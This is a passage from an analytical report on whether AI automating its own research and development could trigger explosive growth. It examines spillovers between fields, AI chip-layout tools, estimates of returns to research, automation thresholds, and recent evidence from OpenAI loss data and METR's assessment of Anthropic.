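| 10 | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| 20 | 12% | 12% | 13% |

Frequent input from science triples the growth rate when there are five principles, because invention otherwise keeps running out of combinations, but it makes no real difference over the length of the simulation when there are twenty. A single constant φ can't describe a link like this, which is strong when the receiving field is stuck and close to zero otherwise. The exchange keeps growth near the 12.5 percent that combining ideas allows, but doesn't make it accelerate.

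Two features of each technology determine how much it gains from the common pool. The first, d, is the number of parts that a change to one part affects, including the part itself. The number of ideas that engineers can use grows as the pool to the power 1/d, so with d = 2, a hundredfold larger pool gives only ten times as many usable ideas. The second, A, is the exponent that relates performance to a design variable such as size. A technology's rate of improvement is the growth rate of the pool multiplied by A/d.

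A is about 1 for combustion engines but at least 3 for chips, because shrinking a chip's parts makes them switch faster and also fits more of them into the same space. Chips have improved about seven times as fast as engines, so differences in d would have to account for the remaining factor of about 2.3. Basnet and Magee consider values of d from 1 to 6 reasonable. Combined with values of A from 1 to 4, this means improvement rates can vary 24-fold, just enough to cover the observed 22-fold range. They report that patent data support the predicted effect of d, but they had only a couple of examples for A.

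If this model is right, comparing technologies shows how easily each can absorb ideas but tells us very little about φ, because the same ideas reach every field at the same time.

### AI that helps to design chips

The link from AI to chips matters most for the loops described earlier, and engineers can observe it more directly. The best-known case is AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges large blocks, such as memory, on the surface of a chip. It places one block at a time, receives a score based on measures such as estimated wire length, and learns from chips it has already laid out. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than ones that took engineers months.

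In 2024 Google DeepMind published figures for three generations of its AI chips. AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third. Its layouts used 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 percent less wire than the engineers' layouts.

Critics dispute that the method is better than existing software. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt it from Google's public code and their own versions of the missing parts for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, and a commercial program both generally did better in their tests. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the critics had skipped the training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. The critics published an updated assessment in 2025, with a stronger version of simulated annealing, and stood by their conclusion.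 Outsiders can't settle the matter on Google's own chips because the designs are secret.

The spillover from AI to chip research is the improvement over the best tools that would exist without AI, but Google's percentages compare AlphaChip with human engineers. In one small case, AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future AI chip, and the chip's designers confirmed that the new circuit worked. But the standard software used later in the design process found the same saving independently, so AI made the discovery earlier without improving the chip.

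Even an undisputed gain in layout would not give a value for φ. Wires that are 6 percent shorter do not make a chip 6 percent faster, and a better layout raises the level of chip performance, while φ describes an effect on the speed of improvement. Suppose that chips get 40 percent better with each generation and that an AI tool makes every chip 6 percent better than it would otherwise have been. The first generation to use the tool is 48 percent better than the one before, but the next improves by only 40 percent again. For chips to keep improving faster, the tool has to free up effort for further research or keep getting better itself.

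### How to measure a spillover

An experiment could measure φ more directly. A company with many chip-design teams could give randomly chosen teams a more capable AI system, keep the number of engineers and the computing budget the same for all teams, and compare how fast their designs improved over several generations. If AI that was twice as capable by some agreed measure made designs improve 5 percent faster, φ would be log 1.05/log 2, or about 0.07. The teams would have to keep their discoveries to themselves, or the comparison group would benefit too and the estimate would be too low.

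Nobody can randomise whole fields, so Liu and Ma use changes in the tax treatment of research, which affect some fields more than others. When a tax change leads to more research in an upstream field, the increase is less likely to have the same cause as a boom downstream. They find that a field's patenting responds to earlier patenting upstream but not to patenting downstream. This is the best evidence so far that knowledge flows along the citation links. A similar study that measured performance instead of patents and controlled for each field's own research spending would come much closer to measuring φ.

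Measuring a loop requires two such studies, because researchers cannot separate φ_S from φ_H using a change that affects software and chips at once. They would need one event that affected only chips at first, such as a delay at a supplier of chip-making machines, and another that affected only software. They would also have to follow the effects for years, because a short study would miss benefits that take a decade to appear.

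When Davidson and his co-authors put numbers into their coupled model, they set direct spillovers between fields to zero and derive all the coupling from automation. They therefore don't need to estimate how much advances in one field directly help another. If direct spillovers exist, this assumption makes the threshold look harder to reach than it is.

But ignoring spillovers can also bias estimates of the returns to research upward. Suppose that research effort in a field grows by 4 percent a year and that its true r is 0.5, so its own research sustains growth of 2 percent. If discoveries in other fields sustain another 2 percent, the technology grows by 4 percent a year. Dividing the growth of the technology by the growth of its research effort then gives an r of 1, twice the true value.

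## How much automation the threshold requires

The explosion condition depends on labour's share of income, the automation shares, and the returns to research, r, in software, chips and general technology. Labour's share, 1 − α, is about 0.6, and the automation shares are the quantities to vary. Estimates of r for chips and for the whole economy draw on decades of data, while those for AI software draw on much less and range from below 1 to above 1.

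### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide a technology's growth rate by that of its research effort, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the naive method. Total factor productivity in the United States grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15 percent, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the fall in research productivity with the advance in the technology and got about 0.32. Their data on chips give an r of about 5. In percentage terms, additional research has therefore improved chips about sixteen times as much as it has improved productivity in general.

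Dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of its research effort gives the correct r only in balanced growth. Research effort determines how fast a technology improves, so a change in effort takes time to have its full effect on the technology's level. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so the true r is 1. In a young field, the technology initially improves by 20 percent a year while research effort grows by 5 percent. The technology's growth rate will eventually fall to 5 percent, but it averages 15 percent over the first ten years, which gives an estimated r of 3. Using the average over the first fifty years still gives 1.9.

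A hiring boom has the opposite effect. If the same field had settled into balanced growth at 5 percent and its research effort then started growing by 40 percent a year, the technology would grow by an average of only about 8 percent a year over the next five years. Dividing 8 by 40 would give an r of 0.2. AI is a young field with a hiring boom, so it isn't obvious whether the method overstates or understates r.

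Stockfish, an open-source chess program, shows how large the error can be. Erdil and colleagues measured its efficiency by how little computation it needs to play at a given strength, and its research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of 2.4 for r. They then fitted Jones's equation to the daily data, allowing for random shocks and sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when the program began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. The fit gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83 (standard error 0.15). With these values, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year.

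This is the best data set on returns to software research, but it can't establish whether r is above or below 1. It also measures research effort in tests rather than people, so AI that proposed more changes to Stockfish without adding computers to test them might achieve less than expected from an r of 0.83.

### What to count as research

In the American economy, productivity and research effort rose almost in step. Their correlation is 0.97, which makes λ and β hard to estimate separately. For that purpose, 67 years of data are about as informative as three. The ratio of the two is easier to estimate. Erdil and colleagues obtained 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, assuming that more research helps at all. But they couldn't rule out that λ is zero, in which case the measured research had no effect on productivity. Few economists would believe that, but because the data don't exclude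 it, the figure of 0.32 depends partly on a prior belief that research matters.

The result also depends on whose research counts. For chess programs, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. A narrow count usually starts from a lower base and grows faster, which makes r smaller. Bloom and colleagues examined many technologies that they didn't report, often because they couldn't match research to results. For example, Nordhaus had compiled a long series on the price of light, but that price depended on work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and Bloom's team didn't know how to add up the relevant research. In 2021 Alexey Guzey and co-authors objected that the results, especially for chips, change under other reasonable measures of research effort.

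A count of researchers can also overstate how much effort has grown. If the most able people enter a field first, later recruits add less than the average. For chip density, simple division using the 18-fold rise in researchers gives an r of 4.6. If lower average ability meant that effective effort rose only ninefold, r would be 6. Spillovers from other fields bias the estimate upwards instead, as explained above, and nobody has measured how far these errors cancel.

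### Returns to software research

Erdil and colleagues also studied four areas of software for which they had only a single long-run rate of improvement. They counted the people who had published papers in each area, then combined the growth rate of that count and the rate of improvement with a deliberately vague prior distribution for r, which had a median of 1 and a 90 percent range of 0.03 to 37.5. In the table, SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints.

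| Area | Efficiency doubled every | r by division | r, median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but SAT solvers are the only area whose whole range is above 1. We also can't check whether Jones's equation fits with only one observation per area. The table does show that faster progress doesn't necessarily mean higher returns. Computer vision improved more than eight times as fast as linear programming, but division gives nearly the same r for both because the number of people publishing on computer vision also grew almost nine times as fast.

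The rate at which language models improve is uncertain. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson start from an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months. This estimate excludes improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting. The cost of running a model of given ability has halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that drop comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time between the two, about six months.

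If software has a doubling time of six months, r is above 1 when research effort takes longer than six months to double. Forethought measures effort by the number of human researchers in the field and concludes that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. The choice of doubling time matters, since an r of 1.2 based on six months would become 0.9 with eight months.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, arrive at 1.2 to 1.8 for frontier AI, but stress that the data are weak. Counts of papers leave out ideas from other fields, and counts of a company's own staff leave out what it learns from universities and competitors. They propose experiments instead, including one that would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI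 companies among the biggest unknowns that the companies could resolve by publishing data.

Staff numbers also leave out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Suppose software improves by 100 percent a year, while staff grow by 70 percent and computing power by 130 percent. Dividing software growth by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.4. If both inputs count equally, research effort grows by 100 percent and r is 1. If AI then increases only the labor while computing power stays fixed, only half of the research effort scales, so the return that matters for a software explosion is 0.5.

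Davidson made a modest correction of this kind in an earlier estimate. He reasoned that the most important experiments are close to full scale, and that their number had not risen because training runs had grown too. He lowered his median estimate only to about 3, well above the later range of 1.2 to 1.8. The difference shows how much these figures depend on judgement.

### Gains that depend on scale

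Another problem is how to measure progress. Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that language models needed 22,000 times less computing power in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct this gain from the innovations behind it. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, such as better ways to encode word order or adjust a model during training, and measured how much computing power each improvement saved.

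Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of neural network that dominated language modelling in the mid-2010s. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for innovations they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

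They found most of the rest by training larger models. The Transformer, which began replacing the LSTM in 2017, has an advantage that grows with computing power. Its lead widened from 7.9-fold to 29-fold when the two were compared at a better level of performance. By extrapolation, switching to an early Transformer cuts the computation needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 training budgets. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more at larger scale, contributes another factor of 3.7. Improvements that help equally at every scale contribute a factor of only 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two innovations that depend on scale account for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. At a training budget of 10^16 arithmetic operations, about a millionth of a large budget in 2023, all the progress since 2012 might amount to a factor of 20.

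Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the large figures from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The result is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled with more careful tuning. The researchers also did not run experiments on training data, which may explain part of the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000. But the dependence on scale appears in the experiments themselves, and it affects every estimate of r for AI software.

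A company that used the same algorithm every year and only trained larger models could still appear to improve its algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the apparent gain would be about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, if training budgets grew as they have in the past. There would be no gain when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If the company's research staff grew by 40 percent a year, dividing the LSTM-based growth rate by the staff growth rate would give an r of about 1.5, even though the staff had not improved the algorithm.

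The true r could still be well above zero. By this reconstruction, replacing 2012 algorithms with 2023 ones would cut the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of about 3,360. But the example undermines the assumption that efficiency rose steadily in response to research, because most of the gain came from two discoveries whose value grew as companies bought more chips. The average growth rate over such a period is weak evidence of how often a larger research force would make similar discoveries.

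Scale dependence weakens feedback the most in the one-field model, where the stock of chips is fixed, so Davidson lowers r further. As hardware grew, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at previously unexplored scales, and each new scale may have offered its own easy discoveries. On a fixed stock of chips, those discoveries would run out. Innovations that look modest in small tests would also be hard to recognise without larger tests. If chips improve as well, scale dependence can strengthen the feedback between fields, because better hardware makes software research more productive. Davidson and colleagues set this direct spillover to zero.

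### The thresholds

In their calibration, Davidson and colleagues set r at 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general technology. Dividing 0.32 by labour's share of 0.6 gives 0.53, and the explosion condition becomes

fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

where fS, fH, fA and fY are the automation shares in software research, chip research, general research and ordinary production. If one share rises while the others stay at zero, or several rise together, the threshold lies at the following levels.

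| What AI automates | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and chip research equally | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100% |

Automating general research alone is never enough to reach the threshold for explosive growth, because its contribution can't exceed 0.53. Automating all software research brings the economy exactly to the threshold, so any automation of another sector takes it past that point.

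The 13 percent threshold applies to the automation share, f, which covers only tasks where AI labour takes the place of people. AI labour grows with both software and chips. The machines that already do most of the tasks in private business, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate, count as capital in this model, so they don't add to f. With the Cobb–Douglas form, and if employers pay for each kind of labour according to what it adds to output, f is also AI's share of the total cost of human and AI labour. The threshold would then correspond to AI making up 13 percent of that cost in every sector, which company accounts could in principle show.

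Much of the debate about an intelligence explosion concerns r in software, and the threshold for automating software alone is very sensitive to it. Ho and Whitfill give a range of 1.2 to 1.8 for r. AI would need to do 83 percent of software research at the low end of that range and 56 percent at the high end. With the value from chess, 0.83, even complete automation would not reach the threshold.

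But when AI automates all four sectors equally, the value of r in software hardly affects the threshold, which is 14 percent if r is 0.83 and 12 percent if it is 1.8. Chip research supplies two thirds of the sum, so the low threshold depends mainly on r being 5 for chips. If r for chips were actually 2.5, AI would have to do 20 percent of tasks in every sector, and if it were 1, 28 percent.

Combining full automation in software with a little automation elsewhere is more robust. If r in software is 0.83, full automation there contributes 0.83, and AI has to do only 2.7 percent of the tasks in the other three sectors to supply the rest. If, in addition, r for chips is only 1, the requirement rises to about 7 percent. On these numbers, if AI will soon do all software research, showing that r in software is slightly below 1 isn't enough to rule out an explosion. The fading of AI's leverage,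 described earlier, is a more effective objection because it lowers every term at once.

### From a threshold to a date

Davidson and colleagues simulated a sudden rise in automation to find out how long an explosion would take. The automation shares jump to new values and stay there, while the starting rates of progress match recent trends in AI. The table adds the value of the explosion condition for each case.

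| Automation | Sum in the explosion condition | Time until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 years |

Automating 20 percent of every sector gives a larger sum than automating all software research and 5 percent elsewhere, but the feedback takes about three years longer to arrive. The sum does not measure this delay. Software now improves much faster than chips or the economy as a whole, so when AI does all the software research, the strongest feedback runs through the sector that responds most quickly. Automating software research therefore matters more for timing than automating chip research, although the first table of thresholds could suggest that chip research is the most important place for automation.

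These dates are less reliable than the thresholds. Davidson and his co-authors admit that the simulation involves implausible investment rates. If people invested less, the explosion would come later, but the threshold would not change, because it does not depend on the fraction of output that goes into new capital or chips, as long as that fraction is constant. Automation also arrives all at once in the simulation. A gradual rise would delay the singularity, although further automation after the threshold would then bring it forward.

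Both the thresholds and the dates assume that the returns measured on human research also apply to AI, but r could be lower or higher for AI. It would be lower if copies of one model have much the same ideas and so duplicate one another's work more than people do. But people expanding a field have to recruit less able colleagues or train beginners, and copying the best available model avoids both, which could make r higher. The historical data include no research workforce that grew by copying, so they can't be used to tell which is more likely.

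The estimates of r also come from periods in which research effort grew by a few percent to perhaps 100 percent a year, whereas near a singularity it would double within weeks. In the data on American productivity, the best-known data set, growth was so steady that λ and β cannot be estimated separately. This matters little for the thresholds, which use only the ratio of the two, but a forecast of six years also depends on the difference between them.

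### Earlier models

Davidson and colleagues keep their model small enough to solve by hand, partly by choosing the automation shares as inputs. Two larger simulations had tried to predict those shares. Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, multiplied the computing power of the largest training run by the efficiency of its algorithms and assumed that AI could do more tasks as this product grew. In the simulation, automation then sped up research on software and chips and attracted more investment. His median estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive work, by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. He estimated the returns to research by dividing growth rates, the method that overstated r almost threefold for Stockfish.

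GATE, published by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues in 2025, combines a similar model of AI progress with a model of the whole economy. In GATE, investment depends on expected returns, and raising it quickly is costly. This addresses the weakness that Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge in their own simulation. However, GATE has many parameters, many of them uncertain, and its results are harder to trace to any one of them.

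GATE also assumes that algorithms become more efficient at a smooth exponential rate, whatever the scale of computing. Gundlach and colleagues question this assumption and name GATE among the forecasts that make it. If they are right, a shortage of power or chips would slow AI both by limiting the size of training runs and by slowing progress in algorithms.

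## Whether feedback in AI research is now strong enough

The explosion condition takes automation shares as inputs, but AI companies don't publish the figures outsiders would need to calculate them. Cunningham and colleagues propose a test of the software loop that doesn't need automation shares. It combines three quantities: how much research effort rises when AI improves, how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, and how much AI improves when algorithms do. If an improvement in AI leads through these steps to a further improvement larger than the first, progress can accelerate even with a fixed number of researchers and chips.

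### Three factors and a threshold

Let research effort include people, AI systems and the computing power for experiments. In Jones's research equation, algorithmic efficiency A then has a growth rate proportional to effort^λ × A^(−β). Suppose that a 1 percent gain in A raises AI capability by v percent, and that a 1 percent gain in capability raises research effort by u percent. Each 1 percent gain in A then changes A's own growth rate by λuv − β percent. The growth rate rises if λuv is greater than β or, after dividing by β, if

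r × u × v > 1

When AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, a 1 percent gain in efficiency increases research labour by 1 percent. Then uv is 1, and the test reduces to the one-field condition, r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They define capability as the exponential of this score, so u is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point, and v is the number of points AI gains when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.72).

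They set v at 6.5, the slope they get when they compare models' scores with the computing power used to train them. Doubling the computing power adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold.

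With these values, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, so each extra point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive to meet the condition.

A longer comparison gives an estimate of what each point actually contributes. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent a point. The product of the three factors is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half of the value needed to pass the test. The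 test would have been passed if the same 16 points had raised research effort nearly twelvefold.

### How firm the 9 percent is

The fourfold gain comes from a staff survey in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, and use it to show that even a generous figure falls short. The survey was also about a different model from the one whose score they use, so the 16 points may not be the right number to divide by.

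Making researchers four times as productive also raises research effort by less than fourfold, because research needs computing power as well. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third in a Cobb–Douglas formula, making it four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or 1.59, which works out to 3 percent a point instead of 9.

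However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. For example, if productivity had grown only 1.4-fold over the first eight points and fourfold over all 16, the gain per point would be about 4 percent in the first half and 13 percent in the second, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be increasing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes figures from Anthropic that also suggest an increase: the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

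Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate u without surveys. If a company divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each input is equally useful, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort by 1 percent times AI labour's share of spending. They infer from Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more computing power for running AI researchers.

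No company has published the spending share, but one can calculate how large it must be for u to reach the threshold of 0.154. If a point is worth 30 percent more computing power, running AI researchers must account for 51 percent of research spending. If a point is worth only 15 percent more, u would fall just short even if a company spent its whole research budget on running them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This means u is probably rising, but it could still be low because the starting share may have been tiny.

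### If algorithms improve faster

The estimate of r is no more certain than that of u. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The table adds a sensitivity check that is not in their paper, varying only this growth rate while keeping v at 6.5 and the growth of research effort at threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Required rise in effort per ECI point |
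|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All of model development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All of model development | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, the requirement falls below 9 percent, so the conclusion changes and the feedback is already strong enough. But this assumes that research effort only tripled. If it grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, the requirement would rise above 9 percent. Research effort may well have grown that fast, given how quickly OpenAI expanded its use of AI for coding. If u is actually 3 percent, the feedback is too weak in every row.

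The value of v is also in doubt. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms help only when developers train larger models. If so, better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would add fewer points than extra computing power would, and u would have to be higher.

The test also leaves out the revenue loops described earlier, whose contributions add to the software loop's. If the software loop contributes 0.56, the revenue loops would have to contribute 0.44 for the total to reach 1, and nobody has estimated how much they contribute. The calculation is therefore evidence against an acceleration driven by software alone, but it provides little evidence about one that also draws on growing revenue.

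### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

A general index like the ECI may also measure the wrong abilities, because the software loop needs only narrow ones, and broad ones may improve more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gap to be widest between tasks where a computer can check the result, such as writing faster code, and tasks where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

Broad capabilities accelerate along with algorithms if a given percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency, A, always improves them by the same percentage, but they may not if this effect weakens as A rises. Suppose each doubling of A raises its growth rate by 15 percent but reduces the effect of a given percentage gain in A on broad capabilities by 19 percent. The growth rate of broad capabilities is then multiplied by 1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93 with each doubling, so it falls by 7 percent even though algorithms are accelerating.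 This could happen if, for example, developers had plenty of data for improving code but little for training AI to manage a factory.

Acceleration in algorithms could also be temporary, because AI will probably help with some parts of model development much more than with others. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing the computing power that step needs by a factor of ten cuts the total by 45 percent, and eliminating the step's computing needs entirely would cut the total by only 50 percent. Some methods also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds for a while and then fails.

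They report a similar result from a small experiment. METR researchers had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to people who had contributed to the competition, human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it can't establish where the limit lies, but it shows why a test of AI's first contributions to a problem could overstate u.

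### A threshold further along the path

Tadepalli reaches a less negative result than Cunningham and colleagues. His model requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to exceed 1, and in his central estimates they do, at 1.07 and 3.45 respectively.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop has been while people still did much of the work, whereas Tadepalli's condition describes the long run, in which AI takes over an ever larger share of tasks. AI research could therefore fail Cunningham and colleagues' test today and still meet Tadepalli's condition.

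The efficiency estimate is the weaker part of Tadepalli's case. It comes from dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research labour growth of 0.86, both on a natural logarithmic scale. To get 0.92, he pools four estimates:

- Falling prices for open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions imply 1.17 after he removes the effect of better hardware.
- The computing power needed for pretraining gives 0.99.
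- Image recognition gives 0.92.
- Improvements in language models that help equally at every scale give only 0.09.

The model uses the cost of running AI rather than training it, and the price-based estimate measures that cost. This estimate alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, but it relies on a small number of AI models released over about a year and a half. The scale-independent estimate would give 0.10.

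The result also depends on the denominator, which is the growth in research effort. Tadepalli measures this by staff numbers, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. If he used the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume, his efficiency returns would be 0.84, and the condition for an explosion would not be met.

About half of Tadepalli's random draws met both conditions, but he does not treat that share as the probability of an explosion. His simulations do show that the growth rate of efficiency would be the most useful input to measure. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did. Knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

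### The break in OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI published new data on how well its models learn during pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should track perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that produced major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent.

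Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces loss by less than the one before, so loss should fall more slowly over time if computing power grows steadily. Something else must have changed, though not necessarily AI's contribution to research.

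gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

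The published numbers are compatible with this account. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, and the mathematics model's loss was 0.15 lower than GPT-4's, or about two steps of the same size. Two ordinary steps that arrive late and close together would produce a sharp break without any feedback. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI research is now speeding itself up, the loss should keep falling fast even when computing power and staff grow no faster than before.

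The break may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces, which affects the loss. He reports that Ord suspects a measurement problem, but he doubts it. He adds that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of text for the measurement.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes current models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but noted that loss does not depend on this later stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

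In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend, but the ECI and another capability index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. For the feedback test, loss matters only through its effect on what AI can do in research. If loss fell steeply without a matching rise in capability, the feedback loop would be weaker than the loss curve suggests.

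The loss data therefore don't distinguish the effect of feedback from the effects of larger training runs or delayed human work. To estimate how much of the fall in loss came from better algorithms, researchers would first need to know how much computing power was used to train each model. They would then have to find out how much AI had contributed to those algorithms.

### One company's speed-up

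The most direct attempt to measure AI's contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's internal data. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up its competitors.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main results. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR judged overall that progress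 at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, although it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. This is the only figure in the recent evidence meant to directly separate AI's contribution from spending, computing power and other causes. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't check it against the redacted data. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

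A doubling in the speed of progress is not a distinctive sign of feedback, because progress has sped up by a similar amount before. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models and started to rely more on reinforcement learning. It also notes that several changes happened within a few months, including greater use of computing power to run models, and that one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration.

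The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied heavily on METR's assessment when it revised its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. This is about 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even the most aggressive of their earlier forecasts, from August, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

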